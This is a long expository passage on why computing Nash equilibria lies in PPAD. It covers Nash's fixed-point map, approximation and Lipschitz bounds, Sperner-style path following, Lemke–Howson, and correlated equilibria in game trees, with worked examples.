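The new numbers are probabilities. None is negative, and they add up to 1 because the $x_j$ add up to 1 and the $g_j$ add up to $G$, so the numerators add up to the denominator, $1 + G$. The map is also continuous, because expected payoffs are polynomials in the probabilities, taking the larger of 0 and a continuous quantity preserves continuity, and the denominator is never below 1. The map therefore has a fixed point by Brouwer's theorem.

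At an equilibrium every gain is zero, so $y_j = x_j$ and the map leaves the profile alone. The other direction takes more care, because we have to rule out that a player has gains which the rescaling exactly cancels. Subtracting $x_j$ from $y_j$ gives

$$y_j - x_j = \frac{g_j - x_j G}{1 + G},$$

so at a fixed point $g_j = x_j G$ for every strategy $j$. Now look at the least profitable strategy among those the player actually uses. It earns no more than the average $\bar U$, since an average cannot lie below everything that goes into it, and so its gain is zero. But its probability is positive, and $0 = x_j G$ then forces $G = 0$. The same holds for every player, so nobody has a gain and the profile is an equilibrium.

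It matters that the player uses this strategy, because for an unused strategy with no gain the equation becomes $0 = 0$, which does not constrain $G$. A used strategy with no gain loses probability whenever another strategy has a gain, because its numerator stays the same while the denominator grows.

In the three-player game, take the profile $(\tfrac12, \tfrac34, \tfrac12)$. Player 1 wants to match player 2, so it expects $\tfrac34$ from choosing 1 and $\tfrac14$ from choosing 0, and its fair coin earns $\tfrac12$. Its gain from switching to 1 is $\tfrac14$. Players 2 and 3 each face a fair coin and have no gains. The map gives player 1 the new probability

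$$\frac{\tfrac12 + \tfrac14}{1 + \tfrac14} = \frac35,$$

and the new profile is $(\tfrac35, \tfrac34, \tfrac12)$. Player 2 was the one out of line with the equilibrium, but the map moves player 1. Gains measure what a player could win by changing its own play, and player 2, being indifferent, could win nothing.

Nash also used this map to prove that every finite game has an equilibrium that shares all the game's symmetries. The map's definition treats all players and strategies alike, so if relabelling them leaves the game's payoffs unchanged, the map sends any profile that the relabelling leaves unchanged to another such profile. Applying Brouwer's theorem to the symmetric profiles alone then gives a symmetric equilibrium. In the three-player game, swapping 0 and 1 for everybody changes no payoff, and the only profile it leaves unchanged is the one in which all three players toss fair coins.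 This shows, without computing any payoffs, that the profile is an equilibrium.

### The same formula in economics

Economists use a map of the same form to prove that markets have equilibrium prices. Etessami and Yannakakis (2010), in *On the Complexity of Nash Equilibria and Other Fixed Points*, set the two side by side. Let the prices $p_i$ of all goods add up to 1, and let $e_i$ be the excess demand for good $i$, the amount by which demand exceeds supply at those prices. The map adds to each price the good's excess demand, if that is positive, and then rescales all the prices so that they again add up to 1:

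$$p_i \;\longmapsto\; \frac{p_i + \max(0, e_i)}{1 + \sum_k \max(0, e_k)} .$$

The fixed points of the corresponding map for markets are the prices at which no good is in short supply. The proof carries over because it relies on only one fact about payoffs, that the differences $U_j - \bar U$, weighted by the probabilities $x_j$, sum to zero. The matching fact for markets is Walras' law, which says that excess demands weighted by prices sum to zero.

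For markets the argument also runs backwards. Given any continuous function $f$ from the simplex of prices to itself, the formula

$$e(p) = f(p) - \frac{\langle p, f(p)\rangle}{\langle p, p\rangle}\, p$$

defines excess demands that obey Walras' law and whose equilibrium prices are fixed points of $f$. (The angle brackets multiply two lists entry by entry and add up the results.) Anyone who could find equilibrium prices for arbitrary excess demands could therefore find arbitrary Brouwer fixed points.

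Nash's map shows that equilibria of games are no harder to find than fixed points, but it doesn't show the converse. In the 2005 version of their paper, Daskalakis and colleagues observe that the functions obtained from games are quite specialised, which had led people to speculate that their fixed points might be easier to find than those of Brouwer functions in general. Their hardness proof, which builds a game from a Brouwer function, ended that speculation.

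### Why repeating the map is not an algorithm

One way to look for a fixed point is to apply the map repeatedly from any starting profile, though the profiles are not guaranteed to converge. If they do converge, the limit is a fixed point because the map is continuous, and hence it is an equilibrium. Iterating from the profile above in the three-player game gives the following.

| Applications of the map | $q_1$ | $q_2$ | $q_3$ |
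|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.750 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.750 | 0.455 |
| 3 | 0.714 | 0.702 | 0.395 |
| 5 | 0.758 | 0.510 | 0.290 |
| 10 | 0.370 | 0.217 | 0.255 |

After ten applications of the map, the profile is farther from $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ than at the start. Player 1 tries to match player 2, player 2 tries to match player 3, and player 3 tries to differ from player 1, with each responding to the others' previous strategies.

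Close to the equilibrium we can work out what happens. Let the three probabilities be $\tfrac12 + a$, $\tfrac12 + b$ and $\tfrac12 + c$. If we ignore products of these small numbers, one application of the map changes the deviations to

$$\left(a + \tfrac{b}{2},\;\; b + \tfrac{c}{2},\;\; c - \tfrac{a}{2}\right).$$

Deviations of the form $(a, -a, a)$ halve at every step. Any other deviation has a part that spirals around this line, and that part grows by a factor of $\sqrt7/2$, about 1.32, at every step. So the map drives almost every nearby profile away from the game's only equilibrium. Smaller steps in the same direction don't help, because if each player moves only a fraction $s$ of the way, the growth factor is $\sqrt{1 + s/2 + s^2/4}$, which is still above 1.

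Applying a function repeatedly is sure to converge to a fixed point if the function is contracting, meaning that it shrinks the distance between any two points by at least a constant factor. Etessami and Yannakakis note that Nash's maps are not contracting in general. For example, the map for the stag hunt can't be contracting, because the game's three equilibria are all fixed points and a contracting function has exactly one.

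The method can fail even with two players who have two strategies each. *Dynamics of the Nash Map* (Becker, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2007) studies repetition of Nash's "better response map" in such games and finds three types of behaviour. *The dynamics of 2 by 2 games* (Kitchens, Becker and colleagues, 2008) describes the behaviour as trivial when there is a dominant strategy, one that is best whatever the other player does, as in the prisoner's dilemma. It is hyperbolic in games like chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. It is elliptic in games like matching pennies, where one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ. If the winner of matching pennies gets 1 and the loser 0, the same calculation as before gives an outward spiral with a growth factor of $\sqrt5/2$, about 1.12.

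Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, write that nobody has found a rule that is easy to compute at each profile and leads to an equilibrium in every game from every starting point. The continuous-time version of Nash's rule, which moves each $x_j$ in the direction $g_j - x_j G$, is known to cycle. Moving in a straight line towards some equilibrium always works, but it requires finding that equilibrium first. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022), in *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, proved a general impossibility result, which Biggar and colleagues explain depends on a degenerate game and a demanding definition of convergence.

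The reduction that proves membership in PPAD evaluates the map once at each of many grid points and never applies the map to its own output.

### From nearly fixed to nearly in equilibrium

A grid may not contain an exact fixed point, so a computer searches it for a profile that the map barely moves. We therefore need a bound on the gains at such a profile. The proof that fixed points are equilibria does not provide one, because it relies on a strategy whose probability is positive but may be tiny.

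A different calculation does. Suppose that the map changes none of a player's probabilities by more than δ, and that all payoffs lie between 0 and $u_{\max}$. No gain exceeds $u_{\max}$, so $G \le n u_{\max}$, and the formula for $y_j - x_j$ gives

$$|g_j - x_j G| \;\le\; \delta (1 + G) \;\le\; \delta (1 + n u_{\max}).$$

Next, consider the sum of the squared gains. Each $g_j$ is either 0 or $U_j - \bar U$, so in both cases $g_j^2 = (U_j - \bar U)\, g_j$. And because the differences $U_j - \bar U$ weighted by $x_j$ add up to zero, subtracting $x_j G$ from each $g_j$ leaves the total unchanged:

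$$\sum_j g_j^2 \;=\; \sum_j (U_j - \bar U)\, g_j \;=\; \sum_j (U_j - \bar U)(g_j - x_j G).$$

The last sum has $n$ terms. In each, the first factor is at most $u_{\max}$ in size and the second at most $\delta(1 + n u_{\max})$. No single squared gain can exceed the sum of them all, so every gain satisfies

$$g_j \;\le\; \sqrt{\delta\, n\, u_{\max} (1 + n u_{\max})} .$$

With δ = 0, this proves again that fixed points are equilibria, without singling out any strategy. With two strategies per player and payoffs between 0 and 1, the bound is $\sqrt{6\delta}$. So if the map moves a profile by at most 0.000016 in every coordinate, no player can gain more than 0.01 by deviating.

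The square root comes from the map itself, so a tighter argument would not remove it. In the earlier example, a player can keep a coin worth 1 or throw it away. If the player throws it away with probability $t$, its gain from switching to keeping the coin is $t$. The map lowers the probability of throwing it away from $t$ to $t/(1+t)$, a change of $t^2/(1+t)$. For $t = 0.01$, the movement is about 0.0001 and the gain is 0.01, which is about its square root. The movement is much smaller than the gain because the map takes probability away from a bad strategy in proportion to both that probability and the player's total gain, and both are small here.

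Daskalakis and colleagues prove a bound of the same kind by a longer route. They distinguish two cases, according to how much probability the player puts on strategies that earn less than the average, and conclude that no gain exceeds

$$n \sqrt{\delta(1 + n u_{\max})}\,\Bigl(1 + \sqrt{\delta(1 + n u_{\max})}\Bigr) \max(u_{\max}, 1).$$

For two strategies and payoffs up to 1, their bound is slightly more than $\sqrt{12\delta}$, while the sum of squares gives $\sqrt{6\delta}$. The difference grows with the number of strategies. With a hundred strategies and the same payoffs, their bound is more than ten times as large. Such factors do not affect their theorem, because the tolerance is written in binary.

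The bound in the other direction is also easy. If no gain exceeds ε, then $G \le n\varepsilon$, and both $g_j$ and $x_j G$ lie between 0 and $G$. They therefore differ by at most $n\varepsilon$, so the map moves no coordinate by more than that. Approximate equilibria are thus the same as points that the map barely moves, up to a change in the tolerance that adds polynomially many digits. Etessami and Yannakakis use "weak approximation" for a point that the map barely moves and "strong approximation" for one close to a true fixed point.

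### How far the map can stretch

To search on a grid, we also need a bound on how much the map can change between grid points. A Lipschitz constant gives this bound. It is a number λ such that if two profiles differ by at most η in every coordinate, their images differ by at most λη.

Let $x$ and $x'$ be two such profiles in a game with $r$ players and $n$ strategies per player. We can turn $x$ into $x'$ in $r$ steps, changing one player's mixed strategy at each step. The probability shifted between that player's strategies is half the sum of the absolute changes in their $n$ probabilities, so it is at most $n\eta/2$. Each step therefore changes any expected payoff by at most $n u_{\max}\eta/2$, and all $r$ steps together change it by at most $r n u_{\max}\eta/2$.

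A deviation gain compares two expected payoffs, so it moves by at most $r n u_{\max}\eta$. Cutting off negative values at zero cannot increase the difference. The sum $G$ has $n$ terms and moves by at most $n$ times as much. It remains to see what the division does. Writing $g_j'$, $G'$ and $y_j'$ for the quantities at $x'$, we have

$$y_j - y_j' = \frac{(x_j - x_j') + (g_j - g_j') + y_j\,(G' - G)}{1 + G'} .$$

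Since $y_j$ is at most 1 and the denominator at least 1, the difference is no larger than $|x_j - x_j'| + |g_j - g_j'| + |G - G'|$. Adding the three bounds gives

$$\lambda = 1 + r n (n+1)\, u_{\max} .$$

Daskalakis and colleagues obtain $1 + 2 r n (n+1)\, u_{\max}$. The factor of 2 appears because they count the increases and decreases in probability separately, although every increase for one strategy is a decrease for another. In the three-player game, their constant is 37 and the one derived here is 19. Both are much larger than needed near the equilibrium, where the map sends $a$ to about $a + b/2$ and so stretches the largest deviation by a factor of at most about 1.5.

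For the reduction, only the number of digits in λ matters. Payoffs are written in binary, so $u_{\max}$, and therefore λ, can be exponentially large in the length of the input. But a payoff of about $2^{100}$ adds only about a hundred binary digits to λ, and a finer grid whose coordinates have about a hundred more digits compensates for this. Like the graphs in End of the Line, the grid then has a huge number of points, but each point can still be written with few digits.

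### Other maps with the same fixed points

Nash had published a different proof in 1950, based on Kakutani's theorem, which extends Brouwer's to maps that send a point to a set of points. The proof uses the map that sends each profile to the set of all profiles in which each player's strategy is a best response to the original profile. These sets are convex and vary continuously in a suitable sense, so Kakutani's theorem yields a profile that belongs to its own set, which is an equilibrium by definition. Nash called the 1951 proof "a considerable improvement over that earlier version".

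The best-response map is awkward to compute with. In the three-player game, player 1's best responses are all mixtures if $q_2$ is exactly $\tfrac12$, but only the pure strategy 1 if $q_2$ is larger by one part in a trillion. Two profiles that agree to many digits can therefore have entirely different best responses, so the map has no Lipschitz constant. Nash's map avoids this by making a player's response proportional to the player's gain from deviating.

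Another continuous map adds to each probability $x_j$ the payoff $U_j$, which generally gives numbers that no longer sum to 1, and then moves to the nearest point that is a valid mixed strategy. For each player this amounts to

$$y_j = \max(0,\; x_j + U_j - t),$$

where $t$ is the one number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. At a fixed point, every strategy with positive probability has $U_j = t$, and every unused strategy has $U_j \le t$. So all the strategies in use tie for best, and the profile is an equilibrium. Conversely, at an equilibrium the choice of $t$ equal to the best payoff leaves every probability unchanged. At $(\tfrac12, \tfrac34, \tfrac12)$ in the three-player game, this map raises player 1's probability to $\tfrac34$, where Nash's map raises it to $\tfrac35$. Repeating it is no safer: near the equilibrium, deviations grow by a factor of up to $\sqrt3$.

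A computer can evaluate this map without dividing one variable quantity by another. As *Computing Exact Solutions of Consensus Halving and the Borsuk-Ulam Theorem* (2019) explains, following Etessami and Yannakakis, a fixed network of "larger of two" and "smaller of two" operations first sorts the numbers $x_j + U_j$ into $z_1 \ge z_2 \ge \dots \ge z_n$. Then $t$ is the largest of the $n$ values $(z_1 + \dots + z_k - 1)/k$, so the only divisions are by the whole numbers from 1 to $n$. Etessami and Yannakakis needed such a map to show that, for exact fixed points, circuits without division are as powerful as circuits with it.

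Nash's original map is good enough for approximate equilibria. It uses additions, multiplications, comparisons and one division per strategy, so if the payoffs and probabilities are rational, the results are exact rational numbers of polynomial length. Exactness is useful because path-following methods label each grid point by comparing the differences $y_j - x_j$, and a rounding error could change a label.

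## How does that map place the problem in PPAD?

Nash's map turns a game into a continuous function, whereas End of the Line is about paths in a graph. Sperner's lemma, which is about colouring the corners of small triangles, connects the two because its proof follows a path that can lead to an approximate fixed point.

### Walking through doors in a triangle

Cut a large triangle into small ones and give every corner of every small triangle one of the colours 0, 1 and 2. The three corners of the large triangle must have different colours, and a point on one of its sides must have one of the two colours at the ends of that side. Points in the interior may have any colour. Sperner's lemma states that at least one small triangle then has corners of all three colours. Here is an example with nine small triangles:

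$$\begin{array}{ccccccc} &&&2&&&\\ &&0&&2&&\\ &2&&0&&1&\\ 0&&0&&1&&1\end{array}$$

An edge is a door if its ends have the colours 0 and 1, and the walk goes through a door only in the direction that keeps 0 on the left and 1 on the right. The only door on the outside of this figure is in the middle of the bottom side. It leads up into a small triangle with colours 0, 1 and 0. That triangle has a second door, on its right, which leads into a triangle with colours 0, 1 and 1. The second door of that triangle leads up into a triangle with colours 0, 1 and 2. The walk ends there because a triangle with all three colours has only one door.

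In every colouring, a small triangle has a door only if 0 and 1 are both among its colours. If its third corner is also 0 or 1, it has exactly two doors. The colour changes from 0 to 1 once and from 1 to 0 once around the triangle, so one door leads in and the other leads out. If the third corner is 2, the triangle has one door, which leads either in or out. If the small triangles are nodes and the doors are directed edges, every node has at most one predecessor and at most one successor, and the ends of the paths are exactly the triangles with all three colours.

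We still need a known end to start from. Outside doors can lie only on the side between the corners coloured 0 and 1, but there may be several. If that side reads 0, 1, 0, 1, two doors lead in and one leads out, so a walk might leave the figure again. Goldberg prevents this by attaching extra triangles along the side, each of which joins two neighbouring points of the side to the corner coloured 1. The extra triangles contain no 2, so they create no new solutions, and the enlarged figure has a single outside door, which leads in. If we count the outside as one more node, it has a successor and no predecessor, so it can serve as the given start in End of the Line.

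The colours 0, 1, 2 run clockwise round the triangle at the beginning of a path and anticlockwise round the triangle at the end. Each path wholly inside the figure therefore has one clockwise and one anticlockwise end triangle, and the path that enters from outside adds one more anticlockwise triangle. The anticlockwise triangles outnumber the clockwise ones by exactly one, just as the equilibria of index +1 outnumber those of index −1.

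To find fixed points, we colour the large triangle using a continuous function $f$ from the triangle to itself. We describe each point $x$ by three nonnegative coordinates that add up to 1, and colour $x$ with a coordinate that is positive at $x$ and that $f$ does not increase. Such a coordinate always exists because the coordinates of $f(x)$ also add up to 1. Each corner of the large triangle has only one positive coordinate, so the three corners get different colours. On a side, the coordinate of the opposite corner is zero, so that corner's colour never appears there. Sperner's conditions therefore hold. In a small triangle with all three colours, each coordinate does not increase at one of the corners. If the triangle is small enough, continuity then prevents any coordinate from increasing much anywhere inside it. No coordinate can decrease much either, because the total stays at 1.

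### Cells in the space of mixed strategies

The triangle is enough for a single player with three strategies. With several players, a profile consists of one point from each player's simplex, so we must subdivide a product of simplices. Daskalakis and colleagues use a subdivision that Gerard van der Laan and Dolf Talman published in 1982 as part of a numerical method for computing fixed points and equilibria.

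In a game with $r$ players and $n$ strategies each, the grid consists of the profiles in which every probability is a multiple of $1/d$, for a large whole number $d$. A move takes $1/d$ of a player's probability away from one strategy and gives it to the next strategy on that player's list. Each player has $n-1$ such moves, one for each strategy except the last. A cell's corners are the $r(n-1)+1$ profiles reached by starting at a grid point and making all $r(n-1)$ moves in some order, including the starting point. In the three-player game, each player has one move, which shifts $1/d$ from choosing 0 to choosing 1. The three moves have six possible orders, which give the six tetrahedra that make up a small cube of side $1/d$.

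Each probability increases at most once and decreases at most once in such a sequence, so any two points of a cell differ by at most $1/d$ in each coordinate.

The labels replace the colours. Each grid point's label is the strategy whose probability Nash's map lowers the most, among all players' strategies that have positive probability. A fixed order breaks ties. At the profile $(\tfrac12, \tfrac34, \tfrac12)$ of the three-player game, for example, the map lowers only player 1's probability of choosing 0, so the label is "player 1, strategy 0".

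A cell is called complete if its corners all have different labels and those labels include all $n$ strategies of some player. A full-dimensional cell has $r(n-1)+1$ corners, and for such a cell the second condition follows from the first. If every player had at least one strategy missing, there would be at most $r(n-1)$ different labels, too few for all the corners to differ.

A complete cell lies close to an approximate fixed point. Let $f$ be Nash's map and $\lambda$ its Lipschitz constant. Between two points of a cell, each coordinate of $f(x)$ changes by at most $\lambda/d$ and each coordinate of $x$ by at most $1/d$, so each coordinate of $f(x) - x$ changes by at most $c = (\lambda+1)/d$. Suppose all of player $p$'s strategies appear as labels, and let $x$ be any point of the cell.

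- At the corner labelled with $p$'s strategy $j$, the map does not raise the probability of $j$. So at $x$ it raises that probability by at most $c$.
- The changes in $p$'s probabilities add up to zero, so none of them falls by more than $(n-1)c$ anywhere in the cell.
- At the corner labelled with $p$'s first strategy, no probability of any player falls by more than that strategy's does, which is at most $(n-1)c$. So at $x$ no player's probability falls by more than $nc$, and hence none rises by more than $n(n-1)c$.

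Together these give, for every point $x$ of a complete cell,

$$\max_{\text{coordinates}} |f(x) - x| \;\le\; \frac{n(n-1)(\lambda+1)}{d}.$$

The last step works only because the labelling compares strategies across players, so a full set of labels for one player limits how far every player's probabilities can move.

### The circuits

Each node of the End of the Line graph is a cell, named by a grid point and an order of moves. Most neighbouring cells share all corners but one, and their names are easy to work out from each other. Swapping the moves just before and just after a corner replaces it, if it lies between the first and last corners. Replacing the first corner means carrying out the first move, taking the resulting profile as the new grid point, and putting that move at the end of the order. Replacing the last corner reverses this operation.

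Van der Laan and Talman's path follows the same rule as the walk through doors. When a newly added corner has the same label as an existing corner, the path drops the older of the two and crosses into the cell on the other side. The path begins at a cell that contains the profile in which every player uses its first strategy for certain. The graph also contains lower-dimensional cells, with fewer moves, in which some players use only their first few strategies. The path can pass between cells of different dimensions.

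The rule has the properties that End of the Line requires. The starting cell has no predecessor. Every cell without a successor is complete, and so is every other cell without a predecessor. Either kind of solution to End of the Line therefore gives a complete cell, so the problem is in PPAD.

The circuit $S$ takes a string of bits and checks whether it names a cell. If it does, $S$ evaluates Nash's map at the cell's corners, of which there are at most $r(n-1)+1$, and compares the results to find the labels. It then decides which corner to replace and outputs the name of the next cell. The circuit $P$ does the same in the backward direction. A string that names no cell on any path becomes an isolated node, its own successor and predecessor. Relabelling the strings so that $0^N$ names the starting cell, where $N$ is the length of a name, gives an instance of End of the Line. Any point of a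 cell at an end is an ε-approximate equilibrium if $d$ is large enough, and deleting bad strategies then turns it into a well-supported one.

The reduction contains a proof of Nash's theorem. Goldberg points out that every game has an ε-approximate equilibrium for every positive ε, because End of the Line always has a solution. As ε shrinks to zero, some subsequence of these approximate equilibria converges because the set of profiles is compact, and its limit is an exact equilibrium.

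### The precision budget

The reduction works backwards from the tolerance ε. It chooses a movement δ small enough that a profile moved by at most δ has no deviation gain above ε. It then chooses $d$ so that the bound for complete cells is at most δ:

$$d = \frac{n(n-1)(\lambda+1)}{\delta}.$$

For the three-player game with ε = 0.01, we can use either the bounds derived from the sum of squared gains or the somewhat looser bounds in the 2009 paper.

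| Quantity | Sharper bounds | Bounds of Daskalakis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed movement δ | 1/60,000 | 1/480,000 |
| Lipschitz constant λ | 19 | 37 |
| Grid size $d$ | 2,400,000 | 36,480,000 |
| Bits per player's probability | 22 | 26 |
| Bits for a grid point | 66 | 78 |

Three more bits are enough for the order of the moves, so with the sharper bounds a cell's name has 69 bits. There are $6d^3$ cells, or about $8 \times 10^{19}$. A computer that visited a billion cells a second would need about 2,600 years to go through them all, though each step involves only a handful of additions, multiplications and divisions. (This particular game is easy to solve by hand, of course, and the path need not be anywhere near that long.)

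Halving ε divides δ by four and multiplies $d$ by four. Each of the three probabilities needs two more bits, so the name grows by only six bits, while the number of cells grows by a factor of 64. To get a well-supported equilibrium with tolerance 0.01, we must start from an approximate one with ε of about 0.0000012, and a grid point then takes 144 bits.

The number of strategies has a similar effect. A profile has $r(n-1)$ free probabilities, and the number of grid points grows roughly as $d^{r(n-1)}$. The length of a name grows only in proportion to $r(n-1)$ times the number of digits in $d$, plus the space to write down an order of moves. A game with two players and a hundred strategies per player has 198 free probabilities, so even a coarse grid has far too many points to search, but a computer can quickly write down any one of them.

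### When the payoff table is too long to write down

This construction does not require a fixed number of players. If $r$ is part of the input, names and sequences of moves still have polynomial length. Only evaluating Nash's map may become slow, because it requires the expected payoff of every pure strategy. Summing over all the entries of a full payoff table takes time polynomial in the table's size. But if the game has a shorter description, summing over all $n^r$ profiles takes exponential time, so the argument needs a faster way to compute expected payoffs.

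Graphical games have an efficient way to compute expected payoffs. In the ring of a hundred players, each expected payoff depends on only four numbers and two players' probabilities. For ε = 0.01, the sharper bounds give λ = 601 and $d$ = 72,240,000, so each player's probability takes 27 bits. Each entry in the order of moves takes another seven, so a name has 100 × (27 + 7) = 3,400 bits. In a polymatrix game, each payoff is a sum of payoffs from two-player games, so one can compute the expected payoff from each game separately and add the results.

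Daskalakis and colleagues cite a general condition for membership in PPAD, due to Daskalakis, Alex Fabrikant and Papadimitriou, that all short descriptions of games known at the time satisfied. Its proof simulates the calculation of expected payoffs with small games that do arithmetic, rather than using cells. According to Goldberg, this reduces most standard classes of games with short descriptions, including graphical and polymatrix games, to the problem of finding equilibria of two-player games.

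The condition fails for games in which an arbitrary Boolean circuit computes the payoffs. Suppose a player can either take a fixed payoff or bet that the other players' choices satisfy some formula. If the others toss fair coins, the expected payoff of the bet is the fraction of all assignments that satisfy the formula. Deciding exactly which option is better therefore requires comparing the number of satisfying assignments with a threshold, and no fast method is known for that. Sampling gives a rough estimate, but each further decimal digit takes a hundred times as many samples, and a short input can require many digits because it specifies ε in binary. Even checking a proposed equilibrium therefore appears hard, so the problem may not belong to TFNP, which contains PPAD.

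### Two players and exact answers

Two-player games don't need the grid. Each player's expected payoffs are linear in the other's probabilities, so the points where a path turns solve linear equations and have rational coordinates. The Lemke–Howson algorithm follows such a path to an exact equilibrium. *Finding Nash Equilibria of Two-Player Games* (von Stengel, 2021) explains the algorithm with the following game, in which the row player has strategies 1, 2 and 3 and the column player has strategies 4 and 5. The row player's payoff comes first.

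| | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |
| 2 | 2, 2 | 5, 4 |
| 3 | 0, 3 | 6, 0 |

Each mixed strategy is labeled with the player's own pure strategies that it leaves unused and the opponent's pure strategies that are best responses to it. A pair of mixed strategies is an equilibrium exactly when each of the five labels appears on at least one of the two. If a label is missing, a player is using that strategy although it is not a best response.

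The algorithm starts from a pair in which neither player uses any strategy, so every label is present. This pair is not a real profile. The user then chooses one label that may be missing, here 2, and the row player starts using strategy 2.

| Row player | Labels | Column player | Labels | Repeated label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 1, 2, 3 | (0, 0) | 4, 5 | none |
| (0, 1, 0) | 1, 3, 5 | (0, 0) | 4, 5 | 5 |
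| (0, 1, 0) | 1, 3, 5 | (0, 1) | 3, 4 | 3 |
| (0, 3/5, 2/5) | 1, 4, 5 | (0, 1) | 3, 4 | 4 |
| (0, 3/5, 2/5) | 1, 4, 5 | (1/3, 2/3) | 2, 3 | none |

Whenever one player's strategy picks up a label that the other player's strategy already has, the other player's strategy drops it. In the third line, for instance, strategy 3 has just become the row player's best response, so the row player may start using it. The row player shifts probability from strategy 2 to strategy 3 until the column player is indifferent between strategies 4 and 5, at (0, 3/5, 2/5). The algorithm stops when label 2 reappears. The last line is an equilibrium, with expected payoffs of 4 to the row player and 12/5 to the column player.

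Each intermediate pair has exactly one repeated label, which can be dropped on either side, so there are only two ways to continue. These correspond to the two doors of a small triangle. The path cannot return to a pair it has already visited, because that pair would have a third way out. When label 2 is allowed to be missing, a second path joins the game's other two equilibria, the pure one in which the players choose 1 and 4 and a mixed one, ((2/3, 1/3, 0), (2/3, 1/3)). The paths have an even number of ends in total, and one end is always the artificial pair, so every nondegenerate two-player game has an odd number of equilibria.

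End of the Line also requires a way to tell which direction is forward at every pair, without remembering where the path came from. Von Stengel gets the direction from the sign of a determinant whose columns represent the conditions that hold with equality, in the order of their labels. A step along the path replaces one column and reverses the determinant's sign. Exchanging that column with the one for the repeated label reverses the sign again, so the forward step always starts from a determinant of the same sign. *Oriented Euler Complexes and Signed Perfect Matchings* (2012) extends this argument to a much broader family of path-following methods.

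Kontogiannis and colleagues write out the circuits. The example has ten conditions, since each of the five labels can come from either player's side. Exactly five of them hold at each point where the path turns. A ten-bit string records which conditions differ from those at the artificial pair, so the artificial pair is the string of ten zeros. The circuits solve the linear equations that a string represents, check that it describes a pair on a path, and compute which condition starts to hold next in each direction. All this takes polynomial time in exact rational arithmetic. For two players with a hundred strategies each, a string has 400 bits, and neither ε nor the size of the payoffs affects its length. The construction assumes that the game is nondegenerate, so that no ties arise. Von Stengel shows how the algorithm can also handle degenerate games.

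### Correlated equilibria of game trees

A proof from November 2026 combines an approximate equilibrium with an exact final calculation. It concerns extensive-form games, which are represented as a tree of successive moves, as in poker. A pure strategy in such a game is a plan that gives an action for every situation the player can tell apart. A player who faces thirty such situations with two actions in each has about a billion plans, even if the tree is small.

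In a normal-form correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws one plan for each player from a publicly known joint distribution and tells each player only its own plan, before play begins. The distribution is an equilibrium if no player can gain by switching from a recommended plan while the others follow theirs. When the input is a payoff table, these conditions are linear inequalities in the joint probabilities, so linear programming finds a solution in polynomial time. For a game tree, the same linear program can have exponentially many variables.

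Cheval, Horn and colleagues (2026), in *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD*, prove that finding an exact normal-form correlated equilibrium is in PPAD for any number of players, if players never forget what they knew or did. They derived the result by working interactively with OpenAI's model GPT-6.2 Astra.

Their reduction begins with an earlier theorem by Kousha Etessami that finding an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium of a game tree, with ε given in binary, is in PPAD. If the mediator draws each player's plan independently from such an equilibrium, nobody can gain more than ε by disobeying. But the number of combinations of plans may be exponential in the number of players. The reduction therefore adds the players one at a time and solves a linear program after each addition to discard most of the combinations without changing any player's gain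 from any deviation. For a tree with $N$ end points, at most $1 + N(N-1)$ combinations remain, or 9,901 if $N = 100$.

The last step makes the equilibrium exact. Keep the list of combinations fixed and let a linear program choose new probabilities for them so as to minimise the largest gain from disobeying any one recommendation, weighted by the probability of that recommendation. Let $K$ be the maximum number of combinations and $B$ the product of the denominators of all payoffs and chance probabilities in the game, after rescaling the payoffs to lie between 0 and 1. The minimum is a ratio of determinants, so it is either zero or at least

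$$\eta = \bigl((K+1)B\bigr)^{-(K+1)}.$$

If we set ε to η/2 from the start, the approximate equilibrium shows that the minimum is below η, so the minimum must be zero. The new probabilities then form an exact correlated equilibrium. Although η is tiny, writing it down takes only polynomially many bits, and the theorem about approximate equilibria allows a tolerance that small.

Cheval and colleagues start from a problem already known to be in PPAD and show how to turn its solution into the one they want, so they don't need to build a new graph as Daskalakis and colleagues do. The same final step would not make a Nash equilibrium exact in a game with three or more players, because the players must randomise independently. Their unknown probabilities are then multiplied together, and the solutions may be irrational. A mediator can choose the probability of each combination of actions directly,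 which keeps the conditions linear.

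## How can a game be made to compute any Brouwer function?

The membership proof turns a game into a continuous function and the function into a graph of paths. The hardness proof goes in the opposite direction. It turns the two circuits of any End of the Line instance into a function from a cube to itself, then builds a game in which the players' probabilities have to compute that function. At every equilibrium, the probabilities of three particular players are the coordinates of a point close to an end of a path.

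Nash derived the existence of equilibria from Brouwer's theorem, and Daskalakis and colleagues asked whether he needed it. Their reduction answers this in computational terms by showing that any method of finding equilibria can also be used to find approximate Brouwer fixed points. The game only has to handle a stylised family of functions on the cube directly, provided that their fixed points are already as hard to find as ends of paths.

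### A cube in four colours

The discrete Brouwer problem uses a unit cube divided into $2^{3n}$ cubelets with sides of length $2^{-n}$. Three whole numbers $(i, j, k)$, each between 0 and $2^n - 1$, give a cubelet's position. The problem's input is a Boolean circuit $C$ that takes a position, written in $3n$ bits, and outputs one of four colours. The colour determines how the function moves the centre of the cubelet.

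| Colour | Displacement of the centre |
|---|---|
| 1 | $\delta_1 = (\alpha, 0, 0)$ |
| 2 | $\delta_2 = (0, \alpha, 0)$ |
| 3 | $\delta_3 = (0, 0, \alpha)$ |
| 0 | $\delta_0 = (-\alpha, -\alpha, -\alpha)$ |

Here $\alpha = 2^{-2n}$, so the displacements are much smaller than a cubelet. To keep the function from pointing outwards on the faces of the cube, cubelets with $i = 0$ must have colour 1, those with $j = 0$ colour 2, those with $k = 0$ colour 3, and those with any coordinate equal to $2^n - 1$ colour 0. Where two faces meet, either face's colour will do.

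The task is to find a panchromatic corner, which is one where the cubelets that meet include all four colours. The three-dimensional form of Sperner's lemma guarantees that such a corner exists, and a computer can check a proposed corner by evaluating $C$ at most eight times.

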